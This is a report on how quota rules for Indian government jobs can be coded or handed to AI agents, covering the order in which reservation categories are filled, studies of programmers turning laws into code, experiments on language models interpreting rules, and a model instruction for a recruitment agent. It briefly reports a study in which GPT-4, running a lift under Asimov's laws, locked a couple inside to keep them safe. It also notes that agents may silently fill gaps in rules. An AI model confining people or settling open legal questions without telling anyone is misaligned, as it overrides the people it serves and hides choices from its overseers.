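This policy changes the current result as little as possible. Sönmez and Ünver count someone as harmed by the exclusion if he has no post but would have had one as a member of EWS instead of his own class. Sunil and Vijay each meet this test when considered separately, because each outranks Yamini. But if both competed for the EWS posts, Sunil and Uma would win them, and Vijay would still have no post. Sönmez and Ünver prove that filling the EWS posts last gives posts to exactly those people who, like Sunil, would still win one if everyone who meets the test competed. These people replace lower scorers who gained from the exclusion. Everyone else's result stays the same, and if the exclusion harmed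 nobody, the policy selects the same people as current law.

They think this policy fits the majority's reasoning. A Scheduled Caste applicant can take an EWS post only after failing to get one reserved for her own class, so most of the benefit still goes to people without another quota. Maheshwari had also written that courts should interfere as little as possible with constitutional amendments.

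#### EWS posts first

The second policy extends the over-and-above rule by one level, so that a reserved-class candidate who can win an EWS post does not use up her own class's quota. In the notation used for women's posts, with e for the EWS category, if person i holds a post reserved for one of the older classes and is also eligible for EWS, then all the EWS posts must be full and s(j) > s(i) for every j in C(e). Filling the EWS posts last breaks this condition in the example, because Rekha uses the Scheduled Caste post while Sunil and Uma hold EWS posts with lower marks than hers. Sönmez and Ünver prove that filling the EWS posts first is the only rule that meets this condition and the other three.

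They match this policy to the dissent, because Bhat treated the older quotas as compensation and objected that the exclusion denied people the chance to move out of them. The policy would also fit Prime Minister Narendra Modi's assurance that the new quota would not harm the classes covered by the older ones.

#### All vertical posts together

Under the third policy, the recruiter fills the open posts first and then fills all the reserved posts together, matching people to quotas by the rule for candidates with two traits.

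In the table, the third policy selects the same four people as filling the EWS posts last. The two policies can differ when some applicants are above the income limit. Suppose Sunil's family is above it. If the EWS posts are filled last, Rekha takes the Scheduled Caste post, Uma and Vijay take the EWS posts, and Sunil gets no post, although he ranks above Uma and Vijay. Under the third policy, Rekha moves to an EWS post, Sunil takes the Scheduled Caste post, and Uma takes the other EWS post.

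Sönmez and Ünver prove that the people selected this way merit-dominate those selected by any other rule that meets the three conditions from 1992. They don't assign this policy to either side of the Court. The policy suits someone who wants to treat all the vertical classes alike and otherwise choose the highest scorers.

### How well the policies fit the judges

Filling the EWS posts first matches the dissent less closely than the economists suggest. Bhat would have struck down both new clauses, ending the quota instead of widening it. At the current income limit, the policy would have almost the same effect, but it fits his reasoning less well for public jobs. Verdictum's *No Double Benefits* quotes Bhat as accepting purely economic criteria for access to public goods such as education but rejecting them for jobs, where he thought reservation should give communities representation. On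 that view, none of the three policies would be lawful for government recruitment. Sönmez and Ünver, by contrast, write that all five judges accepted reservations based only on economic criteria.

Sönmez and Ünver call the majority's technical arguments "categorically false". They are right that the quota does not fail without the exclusion, since Uma keeps her EWS post when those posts are filled last. The double-benefit argument applies only when the EWS posts are filled first. If they are filled last, an applicant from an older class gets one only by outscoring the other eligible people who still have no post.

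However, their theorem doesn't guarantee how many EWS posts would stay with the forward castes. They cite an article in The Print reporting that the EWS cut-off was lower than the OBC cut-off in the quota's first two years. Wherever that happens, OBC applicants who narrowly missed their own class's posts would take EWS posts, possibly many, from forward-caste applicants. A judge who believed Parliament had promised the whole 10% to people without another quota could still argue that only the exclusion keeps that promise. But that would be a claim about the amendment's purpose, and it would have to answer Bhat's objection directly. Maheshwari avoided much of that argument by calling the exclusion inevitable.

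### A constitutional choice in the code

The order of filling determines whether the quota mainly helps poor people from the forward castes or has almost no effect of its own. The judges were arguing about something close to this question. Deshpande and Sönmez explained the problem in The Hindu six days before the judgment and warned that an unspecified order would be a loophole.

The loophole also lets officials fill the EWS posts between those of the older classes. Each of the three older classes could come before or after EWS, which gives eight possible arrangements. Sönmez and Ünver point out that an official who wanted to favour OBCs could fill the Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe posts first, then the EWS posts, then the OBC posts. OBC applicants could then win EWS posts without using up their own quota, while the other two classes could not.

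A program may already contain this choice without anyone knowing. While the exclusion stands, every arrangement selects the same people, so testing the program on past recruitments would not reveal which one the programmer used. If Parliament dropped the exclusion, someone might update the program, or instruct an AI agent, by changing only who is eligible for the EWS posts. Aygün and Turhan list the classes as Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, OBCs and EWS. A program that filled the posts in that order would fill the EWS posts last, and so follow the policy closest to the majority's reasoning, although nobody had chosen it.

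Boston made the same mistake with school seats. In 1999 the city promised children who lived near a school priority for half of that school's seats. Sönmez and Ünver report that the city filled those seats before the others, which effectively cancelled the policy until 2013 because local children who could have won ordinary seats used up the priority seats. When officials learned of this, they abandoned the priority. The United States offers 65,000 general H-1B work visas a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. For the 2020 fiscal year, the government reversed the order in which it filled the two groups so that more people with advanced degrees would get visas.

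The government can also change the EWS income limit without amending the Constitution. If it lowered the limit, richer members of the older classes could compete only for their own classes' posts and the open ones, even if the exclusion were removed. Filling the EWS posts first would then no longer amount to abolishing the quota. Deshpande and Sönmez thought the government was unlikely to lower the limit, partly because India lacks reliable data on incomes.

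The present income limit is being challenged in a case that arose from a July 2021 notice introducing the quota for a national pool of medical seats (Supreme Court of India, 2022). Bakshi (2026) reports in *Rs 8 Lakh Annual Income Limit For EWS Quota Prima Facie Reasonable* that the Court called the limit reasonable at first sight in July 2026, but the Court has not yet decided the case.

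## Experiments with programmers and AI agents who are given legal rules

A programmer can choose between policies without noticing, for example when deciding the order in which to fill posts for economically weaker sections. Researchers have tested how people make such choices when they turn rules into code and, more recently, how AI systems interpret rules written in ordinary language.

Different mistakes can lead to the same wrong list of winners. A programmer may misread a clear rule, for example by treating open posts as posts for the general category. She may also fill a gap in the law without telling anyone, such as by deciding that a disabled woman counts towards two minimums. Or she may understand the rule but make a computing error, so that the program gives one candidate two posts. Training and testing can reduce misreadings and computing errors, but a gap in the law needs a decision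 from someone with the authority to make it.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

In 2013 Shay, Hartzog and colleagues presented *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, which later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. In their experiment, programmers automated the enforcement of a speed limit, a rule that seems to leave little to interpret. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, a sensor recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute, and 52 programmers working separately each wrote a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets.

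The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one ticket for every reading above the limit. All the programmers had data on the car's speed and the limit, and the researchers attributed the differences to the programmers' assumptions and legal interpretations. The programmers had to decide how to count offences. If a driver stays above the limit for a minute and the sensor takes a reading every second, a program could issue one ticket or 60. They also had to decide whether to allow a margin. On hills the car exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would fine a driver who was trying to comply.

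The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, and they had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group had to implement "the letter of the law". Others also received a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked. Programs written to the letter of the law often issued far more tickets than a police officer would, since officers usually tolerate five or ten miles an hour over the limit. The range from no tickets to one per reading covers all 52 programmers, so it doesn't show how much the specification helped. The researchers still recommended a written specification, along with rigorous testing.

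Most of the choices the researchers describe filled gaps in the rule. A speed limit sets a threshold but doesn't define what counts as one offence, just as Indian law doesn't specify how many quota minimums a disabled woman counts toward. Better data would not settle either question. The researchers concluded that someone with rule-making authority should make such decisions, and warned against leaving the coding of laws to outside contractors (Robohub's *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

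After the experiment, the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All but one said no, and the other wanted a backdoor that would exempt her. The programmers evidently had ideas about fair enforcement that they had left out of the code.

A program can also depart from a rule deliberately. *Inside Baseball* (2026), a case study of the automated system that calls balls and strikes, found an intentional gap between a clear rule and how the technology enforces it. Anyone checking a program against a legal text therefore needs to know which departures an authority has approved. For example, India's engineering colleges add seats when candidates have tied ranks, and a checker who knew only the advertised number of seats would mistake the added seats for an error.

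### A bankruptcy law in fifteen versions

Legal scholars have often recommended two safeguards for legal software: programmers should automate only rules with a settled meaning, and each team should include a legal expert. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this advice with 25 people in 15 teams. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

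Every team built an online advice tool from the same excerpt of US bankruptcy law. The excerpt lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and most student loans. The teams could search the internet and had up to five hours, but all finished early. The researchers recorded their screens and conversations, then tested each tool with invented debtors with different combinations of debts.

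#### The settled part

Courts agree that each debt needs a separate answer. If someone owes money for fraud and also has a student loan, the tool should give advice on both. Only two of the 15 tools were structured to do this correctly. One came from a pair of computer scientists and the other from a team with a law student.

The teams without a law student mostly erred by misreading the law. Several thought that people could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. One participant admitted that this "doesn't seem right" but thought it was what the text meant. Others concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. Computer scientists spent a median of seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 for the law students, and one participant found the task "very simple". One computer scientist looked up "dependents" and found the definition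 in tax law, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law.

The law students gave no incorrect information when they discussed the law directly, but their written designs were often incomplete. Most wrote an outline of questions and specified where each answer should lead. Several didn't say how to handle a user with more than one kind of debt, so the programmer had to guess. One drew a flowchart that ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, without asking about child support or student loans.

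The programmers then treated these documents as final. One law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team made no further changes.

Some teams also missed computing errors. When one tool failed a test, the programmer ran it again with slightly different inputs, did not see the error and told the law student that it worked. The team submitted it unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

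Members of the two successful teams spent more effort checking each other's understanding. In the pair of computer scientists, one questioned the other's interpretation, looked up the section of the law and persuaded the other to change their mind. In the mixed team, the law student read court decisions aloud and asked what each program file did. The final design was close to code, with an explicit condition for every branch, and the tool combined separate advice on each kind of debt.

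#### The unsettled part

The law lets a court cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship", but it doesn't define the phrase. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they cannot maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two appeals courts use a more lenient test that considers all the circumstances. The table shows how the teams dealt with the phrase.

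| What the tool did about "undue hardship" | Teams of computer scientists (9) | Teams with a law student (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Treated every student loan as impossible to cancel | 1 | 0 |
| Left the user to interpret the phrase | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from an unrelated law | 2 | 0 |
| Turned the courts' tests into stricter, more definite conditions | 0 | 5 |
| Left the question to an outside lawyer | 0 | 1 |

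No team of computer scientists recognised that the phrase was legally ambiguous. Most teams with a law student used the courts' tests but interpreted them strictly, which removed much of the judge's discretion. A debtor could therefore be told that she did not qualify when a judge might have cancelled her loan. Only one team left the decision to someone qualified to make it.

Escher and colleagues conclude that including a legal expert did not lower the error rate for the settled part. One of the six teams with a legal expert succeeded on that part, as did one of the nine teams without. These numbers are too small to show that a lawyer makes no difference there, but they do show that having a lawyer on the team is not enough to prevent serious errors. The participants were students with a few hours to work, and the researchers caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets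 and long schedules.

Some professional systems have had similar faults. The researchers cite a benefits system in Colorado that asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", although no law or administrative guidance used the word. In Australia, the automated Robodebt system charged welfare recipients for debts they did not owe.

The mixed teams' division of labour also resembles professional practice. *Catala* (2021), a paper on a programming language for law, reports that programmers at French administrative agencies develop legal software from a written specification of the law, often without reading the law itself. Interviews at one large administration revealed that these specifications were often insufficient or ambiguous, and that programmers spent hours on the phone with the lawyers. Through those calls, gaps reached someone who could fill them. An office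 that gives an AI agent only a summary of the reservation rules risks the same gaps and ambiguities, and the agent may not ask about them.

Code that correctly implements a specification is still not enough if the specification misstates the law. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had legally trained people convert provisions of Australian copyright law into code. The researchers propose a method for improving both the code's technical validity and its agreement with the law. Both matter because a program could have followed exactly the instructions that the Allahabad High Court approved for police constables in 2019 and still produced an unlawful list.

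### How AI models interpret the same rule

AI systems that understand ordinary language can skip the translation into code, but they still have to interpret the rule. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, to operate a lift under the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids harming people or letting them come to harm. During an imaginary epidemic lockdown, a couple asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift to keep them safe, then released them on the grounds that holding them longer could do more harm. Asimov's law does not specify how to weigh confinement against a risk of infection, so the model had to make that judgement itself.

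In their main experiment, five open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 rules. The models were released in 2024 and 2025. The researchers had adapted the rules from principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule requiring the reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

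The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If p(y) is the share of interpreters who give answer y, the disagreement is D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over the possible answers. D is zero when everyone agrees and, with two possible answers, one when they split evenly. If four of the five models classify a reply as compliant and one doesn't, D is about 0.72, while a three-to-two split gives about 0.97.

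They then wrote 12 instructions telling the models how to interpret the rules, based on methods that courts use, such as keeping closely to the words or following the rule's purpose. They tested these on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no such instruction. Many of the methods reduced disagreement about a rule against unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. The instructions would probably help less with the other rules, where the models already disagreed less.

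When given no instruction, all five models tended to interpret rules broadly, though this varied from rule to rule. A similar tendency could determine who gets an Indian government job. If the Supreme Court had interpreted "etc." broadly in the Central Industrial Security Force case, the Scheduled Tribe candidate would have lost his open post. But a broad interpretation of the Court's 1995 procedure, guided by its purpose, would have helped Scheduled Caste women compete for open women's posts. An instruction always to interpret rules broadly would contradict the Court's later view in the Security Force case and match it in the case of the women's posts.

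These results don't show whether two models disagreed because the rule was unclear and they filled the gap differently, or because one of them misjudged the reply. The rules were also much vaguer than a quota of four posts, and the models judged chatbot replies instead of carrying out a long task. Today's leading models are far more capable than those in the experiment and should misread clear rules less often, but greater capability doesn't settle a question that the law leaves open.

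### Rewording a rule until interpretations agree

He and his colleagues also tested whether rewording a rule could reduce disagreement. This time one model interpreted each rule in 12 different ways, using the instructions from the earlier experiment. A smaller model then rewrote the five rules whose interpretations disagreed most.

The researchers developed the new wording on conversations where D was at least 0.9, meaning that each of the two possible answers came from at least four of the 12 interpretations. In one method, they gave the smaller model three difficult conversations and had it propose ten new versions of a rule. They kept the version with the least disagreement and repeated this for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the smaller model with rewards for reducing disagreement and staying close to the original text.

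The table shows the best revisions, tested on 5,000 other conversations.

| What the original rule required | What the revised rule required | Average disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
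| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Small changes to the rules removed most of the disagreement. Seven people compared the old and new versions, and most of them saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. But a reply that never mentions slavery complies with the new version of the first rule and arguably not with the old one, which required opposing slavery, so part of the agreement seems to come from requiring less.

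The researchers acknowledge that consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author wanted. This could be a serious problem for quotas. Suppose five agents must fill the two posts in the earlier example of Nisha, Omkar and Priya, and nobody has told them how to count Nisha, a disabled woman. If three select Omkar for the second post and two select Priya, D is 0.97. If the agents are told to use one-to-one counting, all five should select Priya, and D should fall to zero.

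An instruction to give open women's posts only to general-category women should also eliminate disagreement between agents. In the five-applicant example from the dispute over women's posts, every agent would then select Lata and reject Kavita, a Scheduled Caste woman with higher marks. Checking for disagreement can therefore reveal gaps in a rule but will miss any fault that all the agents reproduce.

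The choice of test cases also matters. In theory, He and colleagues want the wording that minimises worst-case disagreement, with a penalty for undesirable changes such as excessive length, but their experiments minimised average disagreement over selected difficult cases. With quotas, an average over past recruitments could hide the one list on which two rules differ, and that list may cover an entire recruitment with thousands of jobs.

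### How close this comes to an Indian recruitment

None of these experiments used Indian reservation rules or asked anyone to fill posts under overlapping quotas. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents for legal research, litigation, compliance, advice and office work, and mentions SAMVAD, which simulates how Indian judges deliberate. Simulating deliberation is closer to deciding a reservation case than to recruiting people under the judgment.

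The speed-limit experiment is the closest evidence on gaps in legal rules, because its rule, like a quota, was a number that seemed easy to apply. It suggests that agents given only the text of Indian law could produce different lists wherever the law leaves a choice open. The bankruptcy study shows that people can also get settled rules wrong, especially when they work from someone else's incomplete summary. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, which may know far more law than the computer scientists who took part and may make different mistakes.

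Long recruitments add another risk. The survey reports that language models working alone have had difficulty staying consistent through legal tasks with many steps. Developers have responded by giving them tools, memory and ways to check their work. Some systems translate laws into formal rules that a separate program applies. A recruiter could likewise have an agent read the documents and a tested program select the candidates. This would prevent many computing errors, but the agent could still misclassify a candidate or choose the wrong counting convention before the program ran.

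A direct test could follow the method Escher and colleagues used for bankruptcy, with invented applicants instead of invented debtors. Researchers could give an agent a complete rule and ask it to explain the rule before selecting anyone. A wrong explanation would suggest that the agent misread the rule, while a correct explanation followed by a wrong list would suggest a computing error. Researchers could then remove the instruction on how to count people with two traits and give the agent Nisha, Omkar and Priya. If the agent returned a list without mentioning the missing instruction, it would have assumed a counting rule, whether it selected Omkar or Priya.

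## What a complete instruction to an agent contains

Programmers and AI models often fill gaps in a rule without telling anyone, so an office that uses an agent for recruitment should fill as many as it can in the instruction. In an invented example, a central government laboratory is creating 20 technician posts. It closed applications on 27 February 2026, then held a written test and a practical test, and it must publish its list in December 2026. The national quotas for the four classes and for disabled people apply. The laboratory's own rules also guarantee 30% of posts to women and 10% to athletes.

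### Eleven fields

The last column marks what the law leaves to the laboratory.

| Field | Entry | Who settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups and proof | A certificate in the official form from a listed authority | law |
| Posts in each cell | The numbers in the next table | law for classes and disabled people, **laboratory** for women and athletes |
| Rounding | Roster points 1 to 20 for the classes; the women's and athletes' numbers must add up to 6 and 2 | law for the classes, **laboratory** for the rest |
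| Who may compete for open posts | Anyone of any class who needed no barred concession | law |
| Order of filling | Ordinary open posts, the open disability post, then Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes, OBCs and EWS | law for open posts before class posts, **laboratory** for the rest |
| People with several traits | Each fills only one minimum | **laboratory** |
| Stages | Open list first, both for the practical test and for the final list; five people invited per post | law for the order, **laboratory** for the number invited |
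| Concessions | A higher age limit bars a candidate from open posts; a lower fee or a place on a class's shortlist does not | law for age, **laboratory** for the rest |
| Unfilled posts | The agent leaves class and disability posts empty and reports them; an unfilled minimum for women or athletes goes to the next candidate in the same category | law |
| Ties | Older candidate first, then a recorded draw | **laboratory** |
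| Dates | Facts as they stood on 27 February 2026; the version of each rule by name | law in part |

| Category | Posts | Guaranteed to women | Guaranteed to athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, ordinary | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Open, for a disabled person | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled Castes | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheduled Tribes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OBCs | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| EWS | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The disability post has its own row because disabled candidates selected on merit no longer count toward the disability quota. The laboratory fills this post right after the ordinary open posts, as the engineering colleges do.

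In the field for proof of membership, the instruction should state whether the agent accepts a valid certificate as final or sends some certificates to an official for checking. For EWS, an office may accept only an income and asset certificate from one of the listed authorities (SCC Online, 2019). But a valid certificate does not always secure the reservation. *Union of India and Others v. Rohith Nathan and Another, Etc* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a civil service candidate who had a valid OBC certificate before the deadline. The Department of Personnel & Training checked his mother's salary and refused him the reservation anyway.

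The instruction should also say that if the laboratory ever converts a class's unfilled posts, it must open them to everyone. *How to De-Reserves Reserves* proves that if these posts go only to general-category applicants, declaring a class can hurt an applicant under any procedure that meets the other legal requirements. For example, a Scheduled Caste applicant who missed her own class's posts might have won a leftover OBC post by hiding her caste.

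With these fields complete, the core of the selection is short:

```
for v in [open, open-disability, SC, ST, OBC, EWS]:
    pool   = people without a post who are eligible for v,
             highest marks first, ties broken
    chosen = nobody
    for each person a in pool:
        if filled(v, chosen + a) > filled(v, chosen):
            add a to chosen
    for each person a in pool who is not in chosen:
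        if chosen has fewer than posts[v] people:
            add a to chosen
    give everyone in chosen a post in v
    report any posts in v that are still empty
```

filled(v, S) is the largest number of guaranteed posts in category v that the people in S can fill if each fills only one. The first inner loop meets the minimums, and the second fills the remaining posts by marks. This function therefore contains the laboratory's whole policy on women athletes.

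### Fractions of a post

The national shares rarely produce whole numbers of posts. Scheduled Tribes, for example, are entitled to 7.5%, which is 1.5 posts out of 20. Indian offices therefore use a roster, a numbered list that assigns each successive post to a class or leaves it open. A class with share p gets its kth post at the first point n on the roster where n × p is at least k. OBCs have a 27% share, so they get their first post at point 4 (4 × 0.27 = 1.08).

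IP India's *Post Based Reservation Roster*, which covers a stenographer's job in 1997, follows this pattern. It reserves points 4, 8 and 12 for OBCs, point 7 for Scheduled Castes and point 14 for Scheduled Tribes. The roster continues from year to year, so an office that stops at point 6 starts the next recruitment at point 7.

Two classes can be due a post at the same point. At point 20, Scheduled Castes are due their third post and EWS their second. Under a 2019 memorandum from the Department of Personnel & Training (DoPT), the EWS post moves to the next unreserved point, which is point 21, but the laboratory has only 20 posts. The memorandum also mentions "squeezing", which means moving the last reserved points up the list so that a class gets its full share. EWS gets two posts and nine are open if squeezing is applied, while EWS gets one and ten are open if it isn't. An agent that has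 only the percentages could arrive at either result, so the instruction should state how many posts each class gets and how many are open.

The women's quota raises a similar problem inside the categories. Thirty per cent comes to 2.7 of the nine open posts, 0.9 for Scheduled Castes, 0.3 for Scheduled Tribes, 1.5 for OBCs and 0.6 for EWS, for a total of six. If the agent rounds each number down, it guarantees women only three posts. If it rounds each to the nearest whole number, with 1.5 becoming 2, it guarantees them seven. The laboratory gets six by rounding up the three numbers with the largest fractional parts and rounding the others down.

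#### The university or the department

An office also has to decide which posts share a roster. In universities, this decision moved hundreds of jobs. Evren and Khanna (2021), in *Affirmative Action's Cumulative Fractional Assignments*, reproduce figures that the government gave the Supreme Court for 1,930 teaching vacancies at Banaras Hindu University:

| Posts that share a roster | Unreserved | Scheduled Castes | Scheduled Tribes | OBCs |
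|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole university | 1,188 | 289 | 143 | 310 |
| Each department separately | 1,562 | 119 | 29 | 220 |

Many departments had fewer than six vacancies. A department that starts its own roster at point 1 and has five vacancies reserves one post for OBCs and none for Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes.

The universities' regulator had required a single roster for each university since 2006. In 2017 the Allahabad High Court struck down that requirement, partly because some departments could end up with only reserved posts and others with none. The Supreme Court agreed, and teachers protested. In March 2019 the government restored the university-wide roster by ordinance, and Parliament later made it law.

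The High Court's worry was justified. Evren and Khanna give an example in which every third post is reserved and four departments have two, one, two and one vacancies each year. On a shared roster, the reserved points always fall on the two departments with one vacancy. After three years, all the posts in those two departments are reserved and none in the larger departments are. Universities go through their departments in alphabetical order, so renaming a department could change which posts it reserves.

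With separate rosters, the same university reserves nothing in the first year, although two of its six posts should be reserved. The shares do not become correct until the third year.

Evren and Khanna prove that no fixed rule can always keep both the university and every department close to the exact shares, because a university cannot take back a reservation it has already made. An agent may therefore be unable to follow the natural instruction to do both. Suppose two classes are each due half the posts, and one vacancy arises each year in one of three departments, A, B and C.

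1. In odd years the vacancy is in C, which can give it to either class.
2. If C gives it to the first class, the next vacancy is in A. The university must give that one to the second class to stay balanced.
3. If C gives it to the second class, the next vacancy is in B and must go to the first class.

A therefore hires only from the second class and B only from the first, and at least one of them keeps growing. Both targets can always be met in a single recruitment, so testing the instruction on one year's vacancies would not reveal the problem.

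Evren and Khanna propose a lottery instead. Each department draws its roster at random from a set of rosters that all keep it within one post of every class's share. The departments' errors then tend to cancel out. With 100 departments, the chance that a class exceeds its university-wide share by 30 posts or more is below 5%. Without the lottery, the university-wide total can be off by far more, even if every department stays within one post. For example, if each of 100 departments has three posts, a class entitled to 105 of the 300 could get 200. The lottery is a sensible compromise, but a university cannot adopt it while the 2019 Act requires a single roster.

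### Dates of effect

A rule can state clearly when it takes effect. Puducherry's personnel department passed on a central order that applied the EWS quota to vacancies "to be notified on or after 01.02.2019" (DPAR, 2019). The order gives both a date and the event it applies to, the notification of the vacancy. Court rulings seldom do this. A ruling in March 2026 changed the test for OBC reservation twelve days after the laboratory closed its applications.

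A 1993 memorandum defines the creamy layer, the OBC families too well off for reservation, mainly by the parents' rank in government service. It also has an income test that leaves out salaries. For parents who work elsewhere, the government must decide which jobs match which government ranks. It set criteria for central state-owned companies only in 2017, and it has still not covered private firms. Where no match existed, officials followed a 2004 letter and excluded families if the parents' salaries alone exceeded a limit for three years running. The child of a clerk in a state-owned company could therefore lose the reservation over a salary that would not have counted if the parent had been a government clerk. On 11 March 2026 the Supreme Court held that salary alone cannot determine whether a family is in the creamy layer.

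Rohith Nathan, after whom the case is named, ranked 174th in the 2012 civil service examination. His father worked for a private technology company. The government treated the family as too well off for the reservation, and he got an unreserved post in the police service instead of the foreign service post he wanted.

The government then asked the Court not to apply the ruling retroactively. According to the Supreme Court's order, the government's lawyer said that offices had filled more than 669,000 reserved vacancies in ten years, 370,000 of them for OBCs. The New Indian Express' *SC to set up special bench to hear Centre's plea* (2026) reported that the government also wanted to use the old test for 958 civil service recruits. Their results had come out five days before the judgment.

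On 6 November the Court refused to limit the ruling to future cases, but it treated people differently depending on where they stood:

- The candidates who were parties to the case get the reservation and the posts that follow from it.
- Completed selections stay closed, and people already appointed keep their seniority.
- Other candidates with pending claims must wait for the court, tribunal or authority handling each claim, which may take the March interpretation into account.

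Newspapers summarized the order in opposite ways. The Hindustan Times headline was *March 11 OBC creamy layer quota order would not apply retrospectively* (2026), and The New Indian Express headline was *SC reaffirms stand on OBC creamy layer criteria, says no prospective application* (2026). Each is right about part of the order. An agent given only the first might deny Nathan his reservation, and one given only the second might reopen selections that the Court had closed.

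The laboratory's selection was under way in March and is still open, so the protection for completed selections doesn't cover it. It is safer to apply the March interpretation to each family's circumstances on 27 February. But that does not fully settle the case of, say, the daughter of a manager at a private company, because the government has still not matched private firms' jobs to government ranks. Webindia123's *SC rejects Centre's plea to apply OBC creamy layer ruling only prospectively* (2026) reports that the Court set no deadline for that work. Until the government finishes it, Mahadevan leaves such families to the income test. The judgment describes that test as leaving salaries out, but it also says that salary cannot be the "sole criterion", which might allow salary some weight.

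The date field therefore needs three entries: the day on which the agent takes the facts, the version of each rule it applies, and what it should do if a court or ministry changes a rule before the list is final. In that case, the laboratory should tell the agent to stop and ask.

### A procedure, axioms or worked examples

The laboratory could state its rule as steps to follow, as conditions the final list must meet, or as examples with the right answers.

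| Form | What it settles | Errors it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | One list for any set of applicants, if no step is missing | A result that defeats the law's purpose |
| Axioms | Which lists are lawful, however the agent finds them | A missing condition, or conditions that fit several lists or none |
| Worked examples | The cases they contain | How to treat every other case |

Although a procedure is the easiest form of instruction to carry out, it is the hardest to check by reading. The Supreme Court's 1995 procedure had clear steps but produced the wrong result, and the Gujarat procedure that replaced it omitted a step.

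Axioms expose such faults because they describe the result, and for some recruitments they leave only one possible rule. But a set of axioms can look complete when it is not. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) points out that the Indian Constitution has no precise formula for reservation. The judges of 1992 supplied principles that were rigorous enough for the basic cases, but Sönmez and Yenmez found that those principles did not cover vertical and horizontal quotas together. Axioms can also conflict, as they did when the OBC cut-off moved with each converted seat. A program searching for a list that met all of them would find none.

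Judges and applicants can check examples more easily than any other form, but examples are also the easiest to read too much into. The Supreme Court's 2020 illustration, for instance, conflicts with the steps that the Court endorsed in the same judgment. An example is most useful when rival interpretations lead to different results. The example of Nisha, Omkar and Priya shows which counting method applies, whereas a list on which nobody has two traits would fit either method.

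The laboratory should use the procedure to produce the list, the axioms to test it, and a few examples to show which interpretation the laboratory chose. It should not rank the three, because if the procedure produces a list that breaks an axiom, either the procedure or the axiom is wrong, and the agent cannot know which one the law supports.

### How much to fix in advance

Lawyers have long debated whether to govern by precise rules or by broad standards applied case by case. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit decisions that come up often. Rules therefore suit reservation well, since thousands of recruitments raise the same few questions.

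Economists who study incomplete contracts start from the opposite difficulty, that nobody can foresee and write down every contingency. The theory that Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart developed in the 1980s therefore focuses on who has the right to decide cases the contract doesn't cover. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield later compared the objectives people give AI systems to incomplete contracts. On this view, the laboratory should accept that its instruction has gaps and tell the agent whom to ask.

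People who want everything fixed in advance can reasonably answer that filling posts is much simpler than running a business under a contract. Once every applicant has a mark, a class, a set of traits and a list of posts she is eligible for, the pseudocode gives a result for any combination of applicants, so no unforeseen case can arise within it.

But somebody has to classify the applicants first, and the manager's daughter is hard to classify. The laboratory may not invent a salary limit for her. Mahadevan held that a clarification "cannot introduce a substantive condition that does not exist in the parent policy". The 2004 letter tried to close this gap by specifying a sum of money, a period of three years and a method of adding up incomes. Officials used it for more than twenty years, but its precision did not make it lawful.

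Referring questions to an official carries risks. The official may not answer. For example, the government was given the task of matching private firms' jobs to government ranks in 1993 and still has not done it. An official who sees the candidates' marks before answering can use the answer to choose who wins. An agent may also fail to notice that something is unclear, so "stop if anything is unclear" is a weak instruction.

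The laboratory can reduce all three dangers. For each gap it knows about, it can have the agent work out the list under every plausible interpretation and stop only if they select different candidates. If the manager's daughter scored too low for an OBC post under every interpretation, nobody needs to decide her status. If the selections differ, the agent should send the official the legal question without names or marks. Meanwhile the laboratory can fill the open posts, which nobody's class affects, and the posts for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. Only the OBC posts, and possibly the EWS ones, have to wait. The instruction should also set a deadline for the answer and name a more senior official to decide if none comes.

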